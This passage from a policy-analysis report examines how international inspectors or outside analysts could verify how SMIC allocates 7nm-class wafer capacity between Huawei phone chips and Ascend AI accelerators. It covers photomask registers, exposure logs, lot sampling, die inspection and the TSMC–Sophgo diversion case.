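An inspector who sees wafer starts can report the change in the first month, leaving the other parties about four months to object before the first extra accelerator exists. An analyst who sees only products can't notice the change until the sixth month. By then SMIC has started wafers for another 800,000 accelerators. Even if SMIC then ended the shift, those wafers would still become accelerators unless someone halted or destroyed them.

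Phone shipments might give the analyst a second clue. The same 5,000 wafers would have yielded 2.4 million processors the size of the Kirin 9000s, or about 1.75 million the size of the larger Kirin 9020. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million Kirin-based devices since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an average of about 2.7 million a month. Losing most of an average month's shipments would be hard to hide for long. But phones also take months to reach shops, and Huawei could cover the start of a shortage from stock.

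### The shifts reported so far

The clearest case dates from early 2024, when three people told Reuters that Huawei was prioritising the Ascend 910B over the Kirin 9000s at the SMIC fab that made both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only real hope for homegrown AI hardware in volume*. heise online's *Chinese chips*, based on the same report, adds that the partners had decided to cut phone production in favour of accelerators and that the quantities are unknown.

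The priority may not have lasted. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that a relatively low percentage of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense. Either SMIC had moved wafers back to phones or the 2024 shift was never large, and public evidence doesn't show which. SemiAnalysis warned that the low share "can change quickly". An analyst still relying on the 2024 reports a year and a half later could easily have gotten the split wrong.

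Nikkei Asia's 2026 account of state influence over capacity points to a slower kind of shift. According to a summary by the Vietnamese business publication VnEconomy, the added output will go to China's AI companies under state coordination. The accelerator share can then rise without any cut in phone production. If 6,000 of 20,000 monthly wafers carry accelerators, the share is 30%. If the line doubles its output and every added wafer carries accelerators, the share rises to 65%.

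No report from late 2026 quantifies a new shift in wafer starts, but two Huawei executives have described the competition for wafers. Richard Yu, who runs the consumer business, told reporters before the Mate 90 launch that advanced chip capacity in China "remains very limited" and that Ascend chips draw on the same capacity. He said phone chips were still in tight supply even though higher prices had held down handset shipments. The month before, rotating chairman Eric Xu said capacity constraints kept the supply of Ascend 950s below domestic demand.

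As a rough check, the same Indian Express article cites the research firm IDC's finding that Huawei's phone shipments in China rose 13% between January and August while the market shrank by 7%. That is hard to reconcile with a deep cut in phone wafers around the start of the year. However, the average price of a Huawei phone fell by 14.7% in the second quarter, so some of the growth may have come from cheaper models without a 7nm-class Kirin. The layered chip in the new Mate 90's premium models also takes more wafers to produce, so phone wafers could increase while phone sales stayed flat.

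Ma reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company adjusted its capacity allocation because demand from Chinese customers grew faster than overall demand in the third quarter of 2026. He was speaking about the whole company, so his remark doesn't establish that allocation changed on the 7nm-class lines. He also said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. If the shortage reaches the advanced lines, SMIC and the officials who ration their capacity will have reason to revise the split between products repeatedly.

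### Whether memory or logic is the limit

SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that HBM would replace SMIC's logic production as the bottleneck for Ascends. It thought SMIC could shift capacity from Huawei's phone processors to Ascends if necessary, since Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their chips made at TSMC. It forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, whereas SMIC could produce enough logic for more than 5 million. It also pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography tools.

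On this view, moving 5,000 wafers a month would achieve little at first. Each Ascend 950DT has four HBM stacks, so the extra 160,000 packages would need 640,000 stacks a month. Even if Huawei received all of CXMT's forecast HBM output for the year, that supply would last about three months.

Huawei has partly escaped this limit with the Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. The 950PR is expected to make up about half of this year's Ascends, although SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. SMIC's wafer supply may well limit 950PR output more than memory does. Yu's remarks support this, although he runs the phone business and has an interest in explaining why its chips are scarce. Xu's "capacity constraints" could refer to memory or packaging as well as logic. Most likely, HBM still limits the 950DT, while the 950PR competes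 with phones for wafers.

The two versions use the same compute die, so Huawei doesn't have to choose between them when SMIC starts the wafer. It can store finished dies in a die bank and package them with whatever memory arrives. This weakens the case for relaxing wafer checks during a memory shortage. If SMIC ran the 5,000-wafer shift for six months and the memory came later, Huawei would already have dies for 960,000 accelerators. The warning time would then fall from five months to the six weeks or so that packaging and test take, plus any delay from limited packaging capacity.

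### How often to check

An inspector can work out how a fab divided its wafer starts between products by counting the wafers in the fab, without watching every start. The number of wafers there at any moment is roughly the number started each month multiplied by the months each one spends in the fab. A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes 110 days to process each one therefore holds about 72,000 wafers, or 2,900 full lots. A single count by product covers almost four months of starts.

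The count is complete as long as the interval between visits is shorter than the time a lot spends in the fab. Quarterly visits would be enough if a lot took 110 days. But at the best published pace, a lot with 80 layers leaves after 64 days, so wafers started in the first 27 days after a visit would leave before the next one. At 5,000 wafers a month, the count would miss 4,500 wafers, or 144,000 Ascend 950s. Monthly visits would close this gap and catch most urgent lots too. The inspector should count the die bank on the same schedule.

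Monthly estimates would add little for an outside analyst, because SMIC publishes its accounts quarterly and reports of Ascend shipments are less regular. Comparing finished accelerators with wafer starts from about five months earlier matters more.

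## What photomasks reveal

SMIC's records could mislead an inspector who counts wafers by product, because a fab that wanted to hide accelerators could enter Ascend wafers as Kirins. Masks are harder to falsify because a lithography machine prints the pattern on the mask. A wafer that goes through a full set of Ascend masks therefore carries Ascend dies, whatever product code the fab gives it. Electron-beam machines can draw circuits on a wafer without a mask, but they are far too slow for volume production.

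Masks are therefore the most direct link between a machine and a product, and inspectors could use them to check the limits they might have to enforce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of such limits: a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs. Inspectors could check designs against a register of mask sets and track the number of chips by counting how often SMIC uses each set. Outside analysts never see the masks and have to work back from finished chips, which is how TSMC's production for Sophgo was discovered.

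### From design file to mask set

At tape-out, the customer hands over a layout file that describes every shape on every layer of the chip. *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022) treats making masks from this file as the first half of lithography, before exposure.

The shapes on the masks differ from those in the customer's layout file. SMIC prints with light of 193 nm wavelength, much longer than the finest features, so a plain copy of the layout would print with rounded corners and shortened lines. To prevent this, optical proximity correction software distorts the shapes in advance and adds small helper features so that the pattern prints correctly.

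Some layers are too dense to print in one exposure. Manufacturers can split such a layer's features between two or more masks, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* warns that this can hurt both performance and yield. SMIC makes its finest lines with a sidewall method, which uses one mask for the coarse starting pattern and further masks to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. Either way, the mask set contains more masks than the chip has layers.

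A mask shop then writes each pattern with an electron beam onto a coated quartz plate about 15 cm square. It etches the coating, compares the result with the file, repairs defects and stretches a transparent membrane over the plate so that dust lands out of focus. The scanner's lenses shrink the pattern to a quarter of its width and height, so a full exposure field of 26 by 33 mm takes up 104 by 132 mm on the plate.

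| Process | Masks per set | Cost of a set |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | – | $2 million |
| 16/14nm | 60 | $4 million |
| 7nm | 77 or more | $8–10 million |

The mask counts come from a survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*. The figure of 77 was the number expected for processes below 11nm. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives more than 80 lithography steps for a 7nm chip and adds that, without extreme-ultraviolet light, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. If the 80 steps exclude the repeat exposures, the total is between 92 and 116. The 100 or so assumed earlier for N+3 falls within that range.

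The costs listed in lecture slides by Baas, who teaches circuit design at the University of California, Davis, work out at $100,000 to $130,000 for an average 7nm mask. They date from a 2016 talk by AMD's chief technology officer, before 7nm chips were in volume production, so they are only a rough guide to what SMIC pays today.

### How masks reach the scanner

SMIC has long run its own mask shop. It doesn't disclose who makes the masks for N+2 and N+3, but it most likely makes them itself, as large foundries generally do for their newest processes.

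Each mask has a barcode and alignment marks outside the pattern. Between uses, it sits in a sealed pod in an automated store. When a lot is due for a layer, the fab's control system sends the pod to a scanner, which reads the barcode, aligns the mask and loads settings that include the layout of fields on the wafer. The wrong mask would ruin every wafer in the lot, so fabs have a strong commercial reason to load the correct one. They also take masks out regularly to check for haze, a deposit that builds up under deep-ultraviolet light.

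An honest fab already has most of the data an inspector needs: which photomask was in which scanner, when, and for how many exposures.

### Counting wafers by their exposures

The inspector could turn those data into an accelerator share as follows:

1. Register every mask set for N+2 and N+3, with the identifier of each plate and each spare.
2. Classify each design once. Die size is enough for phone processors, while large dies need a closer look at the design or the intended package.
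3. Log every loading of a mask and every exposure, with the time and the scanner.
4. Choose one mask from each set and divide its exposures by the number of fields on a wafer of that product. The result is the number of wafers.

The register would be fairly small. Liang and Li counted only fifteen chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity. If each had five designs in production, the register would hold 75 mask sets, or roughly 6,000 plates, not counting spares. By comparison, TSMC (2026) reports making 12,682 products for 534 customers in a year across all its processes.

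This example covers one month on an imaginary line that makes a phone processor, an accelerator and a server processor. The phone processor and the accelerator have the fields per wafer estimated earlier for the Kirin 9000s and the Ascend 950, and the server processor's dies are the same size as the accelerator's.

| Design | Exposures of the chosen mask | Fields per wafer | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
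| Phone processor | 880,000 | 110 | 8,000 |
| AI accelerator | 264,000 | 88 | 3,000 |
| Server processor | 88,000 | 88 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **1,232,000** | | **12,000** |

Accelerators take up 25% of the wafers but only 21% of the exposures, because their fields are larger and each wafer needs fewer exposures. An inspector who didn't divide each product's exposures by its exposures per wafer would underestimate the accelerators' share of wafers.

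An inspector can count wafer starts from exposures of the first mask in the set, and wafers that are almost ready for testing from exposures of the last mask, three or four months later. If 3,000 accelerator wafers are exposed with the first mask in June and only 2,700 reach the last one by October, the fab has scrapped, delayed or diverted 300, and the inspector can ask to see them.

Rework makes the exposure count slightly higher than the number of wafers. When a printed layer fails its measurement, the fab strips off the film and prints that layer again, so the mask exposes the same wafer twice. If this happens to 2% of wafers, the 3,000 accelerator wafers in the example are actually about 2,940. At the illustrative yield of 32 per wafer, the 60-wafer difference equals about 1,900 Ascend 950s, so the exposure log should also identify the lot.

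The log is still far more informative than a count of machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on chip production. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable scanners in 2024 alone and that each could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. At 80 passes per wafer, they could process 225,000 wafers a month, around ten times SMIC's probable 7nm-class output. The bound is so high because it ignores downtime and the many scanners that work on older processes.

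### Where the count can fail

A barcode doesn't prove what pattern is on the mask. SMIC could register a set of accelerator masks as a phone processor, or show inspectors a genuine set in storage and load a different set with the same barcodes. Inspectors can counter this by examining masks taken from the scanners without notice. A square Ascend 950 die would be 80 mm wide on the mask, against about 41 mm for a die the size of the Kirin 9000s, so an ordinary photograph is enough to tell them apart. Because all the masks for a chip have to line up with one another, almost every mask in a substituted set would be wrong, and checking one or two at random would expose the substitution.

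Such checks take little production time. A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour loses about 140 passes in a half-hour stop, fewer than two finished wafers require. Telling an accelerator from a server processor of the same size takes more work, because someone has to examine at least one layer in detail or compare it with the design file. This takes time on the mask shop's inspection machines and reveals part of the design.

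One mask can also carry several products, as on multi-project wafers. For example, a 16 by 25 mm accelerator die leaves enough of the field free for three phone dies. The inspector can handle this by registering everything in the field and dividing the wafer by area. Producing such a mixture in volume would be wasteful, because the saw's straight cuts would slice through some of the dies. A mask shop may also put several layers of one chip on a single plate, and the scanner covers the unused parts with movable blades. The scanner uses that plate to expose each wafer several times, so the log has to include the blade positions, which are part of the process settings that SMIC guards.

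Undeclared mask sets are a more serious problem. A second set would cost $8–10 million. At $10 million, that is $12,500 per accelerator for a single secret lot of 800 Ascend 950s, but only about $60 each over 5,000 wafers, which would deter nobody. The best countermeasure is to compare the scanners' total passes with the passes made using registered masks. A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month at 80 passes each makes 1.6 million passes a month. If SMIC ran 500 of those wafers in secret, enough for 16,000 Ascend 950s, 2.5% of the passes would not match any registered mask. A single secret lot would account for only 0.1%, which rework and test wafers could easily hide.

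This reconciliation requires meters that SMIC can't alter and that cover every scanner the wafers can reach. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports that an automated overhead track connects two of SMIC's fabs and makes them effectively one. If inspectors monitored only one building, SMIC could print some layers in the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical scheme for advanced fabs that includes instruments on the production line and continuous monitoring at the site's gates. Gate checks might catch a mask set arriving from elsewhere, but its 80 plates would fit on a trolley and could be easy to miss.

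Checks at the gates would not detect masks made on site. When an outside company supplies the masks, its invoices and delivery records give the inspector a check that SMIC doesn't control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this kind of documentation for components throughout the AI chip supply chain. In-house masks have no such outside records, so inspectors would also have to enter the mask shop and log the plates that its electron-beam machines write. They could compare that log with purchases of blank plates, since each new 7nm-class mask set needs at least 80. This would be more intrusive, because the same mask shop probably serves many customers who have nothing to do with AI.

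Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle in negotiations. A full mask set contains the chip's layout, and a competitor with a similar process could learn a great deal from it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that inspecting chipmaking machines directly may be harder, more disruptive and riskier for secrets than inspecting new chips. Inspecting masks poses much of the same risk to secrets.

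Coarse photographs of a photomask avoid exposing most of the chip's design. For closer checks, SMIC could give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each design file and reveal one layer of the file only in a dispute. The fingerprint would show that nobody had changed the file since, but not that the mask matches it. A machine could compare the mask with the file and report only "match" or "no match", provided both sides trusted the machine. Building one that satisfies both SMIC and a foreign inspectorate would probably take years.

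### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

TSMC's experience is the best test of how much a foundry learns from the designs it prints. It made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, and says it stopped supplying the company in mid-September 2020 because of US export controls. Yet in 2023 and 2024 it made dies that ended up in Ascend chips. The customer was Sophgo, which is affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment.

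TechInsights discovered this by buying a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training AI models, and taking apart its Ascend 910B chip. The firm told TSMC before publishing its analysis on 9 October 2024. Asia Times, citing Reuters, reports a Taiwanese official's account that TSMC opened an investigation, notified the US and Taiwanese governments, and stopped shipments to a customer in mid-October.

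For a short time, the public knew about the die but had no explanation for it. The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* listed as unknown how much the customer had ordered, for how long, and whether it had any connection to Huawei. Reuters then reported that Sophgo had ordered a chip matching the one in the 910B. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it.

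The US government didn't accept the denial. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7nm or better to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. It also blacklisted PowerAir, a Singaporean company that may have helped divert TSMC chips to Huawei, according to the Taipei Times.

### How many dies there were

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, according to a report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the figure at nearly 3 million, according to a Reuters article carried by Claims Journal (2025), and SemiAnalysis later gave more than 2.9 million. The three figures are consistent because the officials gave only a minimum. It isn't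 clear whether the two higher estimates are independent.

The House Select Committee's figure of $500 million for the order fits the whole range of 2 million to 2.9 million dies. A wafer has room for 80 dies of 665 mm², of which 44 would work at a yield of 55%. Two million working dies would therefore take about 45,000 wafers, which implies a price of $11,000 per wafer, and 2.9 million would take 66,000, which implies $7,600. Both are believable prices for a 7nm wafer.

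Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survive packaging. At that rate, and with two dies per chip, Huawei could finish between 750,000 and 1.1 million 910Cs if it used all the dies for them.

Early estimates were much lower. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote of "thousands" of TSMC wafers, obtained through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, and called this volume low compared with SMIC's output. But 2 million dies require 25,000 wafers even with perfect yield. An analyst who relied on the early figure would have attributed many TSMC dies to SMIC.

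### What TSMC knew

No public evidence shows that TSMC, which had the design data and the masks, knew that Huawei was the real customer. TSMC explained in its annual report for 2024 that a foundry has limited visibility of who uses its customers' chips and for what. In its report for 2025, it added that export controls often depend on features of the chip itself that foundries "may not be able to verify independently".

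The second explanation is only partly convincing, even though performance is hard to judge from a layout. Heim argued that the design was recognisably for AI and that TSMC shouldn't have made it for any company based in China, given the risk of diversion. A 665 mm² die on a 7nm process was reason enough to ask questions, even without knowing its exact performance. But Sophgo designs its own AI processors, so the order wasn't obviously implausible.

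Asia Times raised a sharper objection, that TSMC should have noticed the new order's resemblance to the original Ascend 910 because it had already handled that chip's tape-out. The strength of this objection depends on which die Sophgo ordered. Tom's Hardware maintains that it was the original 910 die and that the 910B and 910C have nothing to do with TSMC. If so, a simple comparison with TSMC's archive would have found the match. But TechInsights found the TSMC die in a 910B, and the 910C's die is much larger than the original's 456 mm², so Sophgo more likely ordered a new layout based on the old architecture. Software that looks for identical patterns wouldn't have flagged a new layout, and an engineer would have had to recognise the resemblance. A mask register at SMIC would have the same limitation, so each new design needs its own classification, even if it comes from a familiar customer.

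TSMC has disclosed little about what it changed afterwards. In an April 2025 statement reported by Taiwan News, it promised prompt action to ensure compliance, including due diligence and communication with customers. The clearest outward change came in November 2026, when the US government tightened the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. TSMC responded by pausing several shipments for review, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

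No large penalty has become public. Two people told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, because the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which was $500 million. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) described $252 million as the second-highest penalty the bureau had ever imposed. The highest was presumably still the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, so TSMC can't have paid anything near $1 billion by then. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said it was still cooperating with the authorities' requests, and the only material legal proceeding it listed was a patent dispute.

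TSMC knew the design but not its user, and a monitor at SMIC could easily be in the same position. Not knowing the user would matter less for a production limit than it did to the US government. An accelerator counts towards the total whether Huawei, Cambricon or a front company ordered it, so the inspector needs to know the chip's class but not the customer's name. The name matters once the chips leave the fab and somebody has to trace them.

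### Matching a finished chip to a mask set

The Sophgo case also shows that a finished product can be traced to the factory's records. TechInsights could recognise a TSMC die, but connecting that die to Sophgo required information about TSMC's orders. An inspectorate with a mask register could do both by buying accelerators on the open market, removing the upper layers of a die and comparing what remained with the registered designs. A die made on SMIC's process that matched no registered design would be evidence of an undeclared mask set.

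An outside analyst can learn how many masks an N+3 chip needs by examining a finished one, without entering the fab. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the steps of N+3, including the patterning method for each layer and the complete list of lithography masks.

The number of chips the inspectorate would need to examine depends on how common undeclared ones are. If they make up a share f of the chips on the market, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the inspectorate would need 29 chips if one in ten were undeclared, and 299 if one in a hundred were. It would also need a random sample, which is hard to get if the undeclared chips go straight to a government data centre.

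Teardowns also come late. The 910B appeared on the Chinese market in 2023, and TechInsights published its finding in October 2024, after TSMC had made millions of dies. Examining one card exposed the arrangement but couldn't show how many dies there were. To count them, investigators need the foundry's production data. With a tamper-proof exposure log, they could get the number of wafers immediately.

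A teardown cannot detect a duplicate mask set for a registered design, because dies made with either set would match the register equally well. Only a discrepancy in the number of wafers or finished chips could reveal the duplicate.

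## Fab records, wafer sampling and die inspection

To detect a duplicate mask set, an inspector needs a count of the fab's wafers that is independent of the masks. SMIC already keeps such a count because it has to track each wafer's location and next step to run its lines. An inspector can check these records by opening a carrier and comparing them with the wafers inside.

### The records a fab already keeps

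A fab's production-control system records each lot's product code, customer, priority and route, which is the ordered list of steps the lot has to go through. The route for a 7nm-class chip has around a thousand steps. When a machine finishes a step, it reports the lot, the recipe and the time, and the system assigns the lot to its next machine.

The sealed carrier has an electronic tag, which machines and storage shelves read when it arrives. Each wafer inside has a laser-engraved number near its edge. Many machines read this number with a camera, partly to catch wafers in the wrong slot.

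Wafer sort adds a map that lists the position and test result of every die. Each die design needs its own probe card, so SMIC can't test an Ascend 950 with a card built for the Kirin 9030. The maps are also easy to tell apart, because a map for the Kirin 9000s shows about four times as many dies as one for the Ascend 950.

If SMIC were honest, it could use these records to work out in minutes how many of last month's wafer starts were for AI accelerators, by adding up the starts for each product code. It would not have to name its customers.

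### What would contradict a false record

The product code is the easiest entry to falsify, but the system that stores it also controls how each wafer is processed. If SMIC entered an Ascend lot under the Kirin's code and left the Kirin's route attached, the machines would load Kirin masks and make Kirin chips. To disguise the lot, SMIC would have to create a product with a harmless name and the Ascend's route, or run the fab from an accurate database and show inspectors an edited copy.

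Editing the copy is laborious, though software could do it. Hiding 20 lots means rewriting about 20,000 step entries and making the machines' own logs match. Editing becomes much harder if SMIC has to hand over the data before it knows which lots the inspector will pick. For example, SMIC could deposit an encrypted copy every day and unlock only the entries for the lots the inspector picks.

| Record | How SMIC could falsify it | What would contradict it |
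|---|---|---|
| Product code and route | Invent a product name, or edit the inspectors' copy | The die grid on the wafer; the masks in the scanners |
| Carrier tag | Rewrite the tag, or move the wafers to another carrier | The numbers engraved on the wafers |
| Wafer number | Engrave one number on two wafers | Both wafers turning up in the same count |
| Wafer-sort map | Delete it, or substitute another product's map | The number of dies on the wafer; the probe cards in store |
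| Purchases of blank wafers | Book the blanks as test wafers | Suppliers' invoices; the stock of used test wafers |

The purchase records are the weakest check. Fabs use up many wafers testing their machines, and SMIC's older lines take the same 300 mm blanks in far larger numbers, so 500 secret wafers would hardly show in the company's purchases. Wafer-sort maps can be hard to get for a different reason. A customer may send finished wafers to an outside test company, which would then hold the maps and probe cards, so the inspector would need access to that company too.

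Inspectors also cannot sample wafers that have already left the fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* discusses the same problem for stored chips, where an operator could claim that the ones an inspector asks for have just been shipped. It suggests a minimum holding period, similar to one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. SMIC could likewise hold finished wafers for a week or two before releasing them.

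Employees can also contradict a record. An engineer who has spent months raising the yield of an accelerator knows what the chip is, even if the database lists it as something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore includes staff interviews in fab inspections, alongside cameras and inventory audits. Since a government could stop workers from contacting inspectors, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular interviews in person, so that workers don't have to initiate contact.

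### How many lots to draw

Suppose the inspector doesn't trust the product codes at all and wants to estimate the accelerator share by opening carriers at random. The number of independent draws needed is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the true share, e is the acceptable error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The inspector doesn't know p, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For an error of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 385 draws.

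Each of those draws has to be a separate lot. Wafers in the same lot normally carry the same product, so after the first wafer the other 24 add almost no information. An inspector who examined 385 wafers from 16 full lots would have made only 16 independent draws, and the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Looking for cheating is a different task from estimating a share. If 1% of lots are undeclared accelerators, an inspector needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The formula is the same as for chips bought on the open market.

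Both figures assume a very large number of lots. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts only 800 full lots, so the sample is a noticeable part of the total and the inspector can draw fewer lots. The corrected sample size for estimating the share is n / (1 + (n − 1) / N), where n is the uncorrected sample size and N is the total number of lots.

| Purpose | Very many lots | 800 lots (a month's starts) | 2,900 lots (everything in the fab) |
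|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator share to within 5 points | 385 | 260 | 340 |
| At least one undeclared lot, if 1% are undeclared | 299 | 249 | 284 |

Drawing 260 of 800 lots means opening almost a third of the lots SMIC starts. Sampling from all the lots in the fab takes less inspection, because 340 draws then cover nearly four months of starts. However, it overcounts products that stay longer in the fab, because they are more likely to be there when the inspector comes. If accelerators made up 20% of starts but took 120 days against 100 for phone processors, they would be 23% of the lots in the fab. The inspector can correct for this by dividing each product's count by its time in the fab.

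The inspector should sample from a list of shelf positions and machine ports, and check whatever is there, because SMIC could leave lots out of its database. The inspector should also pick the slot in each carrier at random. Otherwise SMIC could hide a few accelerator wafers at the back of a phone lot, although it would have to separate them for every exposure because they need different masks.

Even a well-drawn sample is too coarse for a strict agreement. An error of 5 percentage points on 20,000 wafers a month is 1,000 wafers, enough for 32,000 Ascend 950s at the illustrative yield. A single secret lot, enough for 800 of these chips, would have a 10% chance of being drawn on one visit that sampled 284 of 2,900 lots. With monthly visits, the lot would be in the fab for three or four of them, and the chance of drawing it at least once would rise to roughly 30%.

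The alternative to sampling is to check every lot, which is realistic if the check is quick. At 800 lots a month, or about 27 a day, a camera at a machine that every lot must pass through could photograph one wafer from each. Sampling makes more sense for slow or destructive examinations.

### Identifying what is on the wafer

The inspector needs only the die grid to tell an accelerator from a phone processor. A designer could try to disguise a large accelerator die as four small ones by leaving false saw lanes inside it. But the wires connecting the four parts would have to cross the false lanes, and the saw would have to leave those lanes uncut. An inspector would notice the wires by looking closely at a few lanes, or the uncut lanes by examining the wafer again after sawing.

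The grid doesn't separate an accelerator from a server processor of the same size. To tell them apart, an inspector has to see some of the circuit, and infrared light may be the gentlest way to do that. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a method meant to let people check the chips in finished products without unmounting or destroying them. Silicon is transparent to infrared, so light shone through the back of the chip reflects off the lowest metal layers, and an ordinary digital camera, slightly modified, can record the image. The method works on wafer-level chip-scale packages, an increasingly common type in which the back of the silicon is accessible.

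The back of a wafer is also accessible in a fab, so the method should work there, although Huang didn't develop it for that purpose. Viewing the circuit from the back even has an advantage during fabrication, because the lowest metal stays visible until the wafer is finished, whereas each new wiring layer hides more of the circuit from the front.

Infrared imaging is far too coarse to show 7nm-class features, so it can't confirm that a die matches its design file. Using light with a wavelength of about 1 micrometre (µm) and an ordinary microscope lens, the camera can only distinguish features at least roughly 1.25 µm apart. That is nearly forty times the 32.5 nm spacing of N+3's finest wires and more than five times the height of a standard cell.

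It could still show the floor plan. A processor core 3 mm wide would span about 2,400 resolvable points, enough to make out memory blocks and large regular structures. Repeated cores alone wouldn't identify an accelerator, because a server processor also has dozens of identical cores. The inspector would have to look inside one core for an accelerator's arrays of multipliers. These should look clearly different from a server processor's irregular logic, but inspectors should test the method on known N+3 chips of both kinds before an agreement depends on it.

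An electron microscope can resolve a die's features, as Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of the Kirin 9030 show. To compare a die with its design file, a laboratory removes the layers one at a time, photographs each in thousands of overlapping tiles, joins the tiles and uses software to look for shapes that differ from the file. At 5 nm per pixel, one layer of a 400 mm² die takes 16 trillion pixels, so a microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would need more than 18 days to image it. Imaging 1% of the layer would take only about four and a half hours. An inspector should be able to recognise a design from a few small areas, chosen after SMIC has handed over the die.

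The examination destroys the die, but SMIC can avoid losing working dies by supplying ones that failed wafer sort, which have the same layout. At the illustrative defect density, more than half of the Ascend 950's compute dies fail.

### Measurements that return only a class

SMIC's customers don't want foreign inspectors to see their layouts, and SMIC doesn't want them to see its recipes or yields. Inspectors need very little of this information. For most wafers, they only need to know whether the chip is an accelerator, and some measurements can show this without exposing anything else.

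| Check | Result the inspector needs | Accelerator or phone processor? | Accelerator or server processor? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die grid | Two distances in millimetres | Yes | No | Die size |
| Wafer-sort map without test results | Number of dies | Yes | No | Die size |
| Coarse infrared image | A class | Yes | Probably | Floor plan, unless a machine withholds the image |
| Electron microscope | Match with a registered design | Yes | Yes, if the register gives the class | Part of the layout |

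The first two checks reveal almost nothing confidential, because anyone who buys the finished chip can measure the die. Leaving out the test results matters to SMIC because a map that included them would show inspectors the yield. A monitor who has to calculate chip output from wafer counts needs the yield, but SMIC could report it separately as a monthly average for each product.

The simplest way to protect chip designs in infrared images is to blur the images. At 10 µm per pixel, a 20 mm die is 2,000 pixels wide, so the blocks remain visible but their contents are much harder to copy. A stricter method would keep the image inside the camera and only light a lamp for "accelerator" or "other". Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with warheads and call such a device an information barrier. Both sides have to trust the device, so each could bring several identical cameras, and the other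 side could pick one to use and take the rest apart. A camera that only measures a die grid would be much easier to trust than one that identifies what a circuit does.

Electron microscopy can't offer this protection, because someone has to look at the layout or at least own the machine that images it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a few experts from each country compare a small number of randomly selected chips with the intended design, under strong information security. The proposal is meant to confirm that chips contain agreed control features, but it would work equally well for attribution. Inspectors would need it only for large dies whose class is in dispute.

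The production-control records also need filtering, because routes contain the order of SMIC's process steps and the number of lots for each customer is a business secret. SMIC could replace product names with codes, attach a class to each code, and keep only the times and mask identifiers from each route.

### What published proposals ask of a fab

Several published proposals would send inspectors into chip fabs, but most are designed for fabs where the main question is how much they make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* covers cheating in the most detail. It combines the meters and gate monitoring already mentioned with checks on materials purchases to catch a fab that under-reports its output. It adds searches for machines hidden inside a declared fab, and compares the building with its floor plans to find secret rooms. It relies on satellites, suppliers'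 sales records and challenge inspections to detect a secret fab.

None of the measures against under-reporting would separate accelerators from phone processors. The meters would count both, and the gate monitors would look for undeclared chip shipments from a site that legitimately ships chips every day.

| Proposal | What it asks of a fab | Whether this separates product classes |
|---|---|---|
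| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Meters, purchase checks, gate monitoring, searches for hidden rooms | No |
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Limits on output inferred from floor area and machine counts; samples of half-made chips | Only if inspectors use the samples for it |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Cameras, interviews, inventory audits; selected chips compared with their design | Only for the chips compared |
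| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | A maximum number of chips, or authorised designs only | Yes, if the list covers every design |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring from fabrication onwards, with methods left to an annex | Assumed to be easy |

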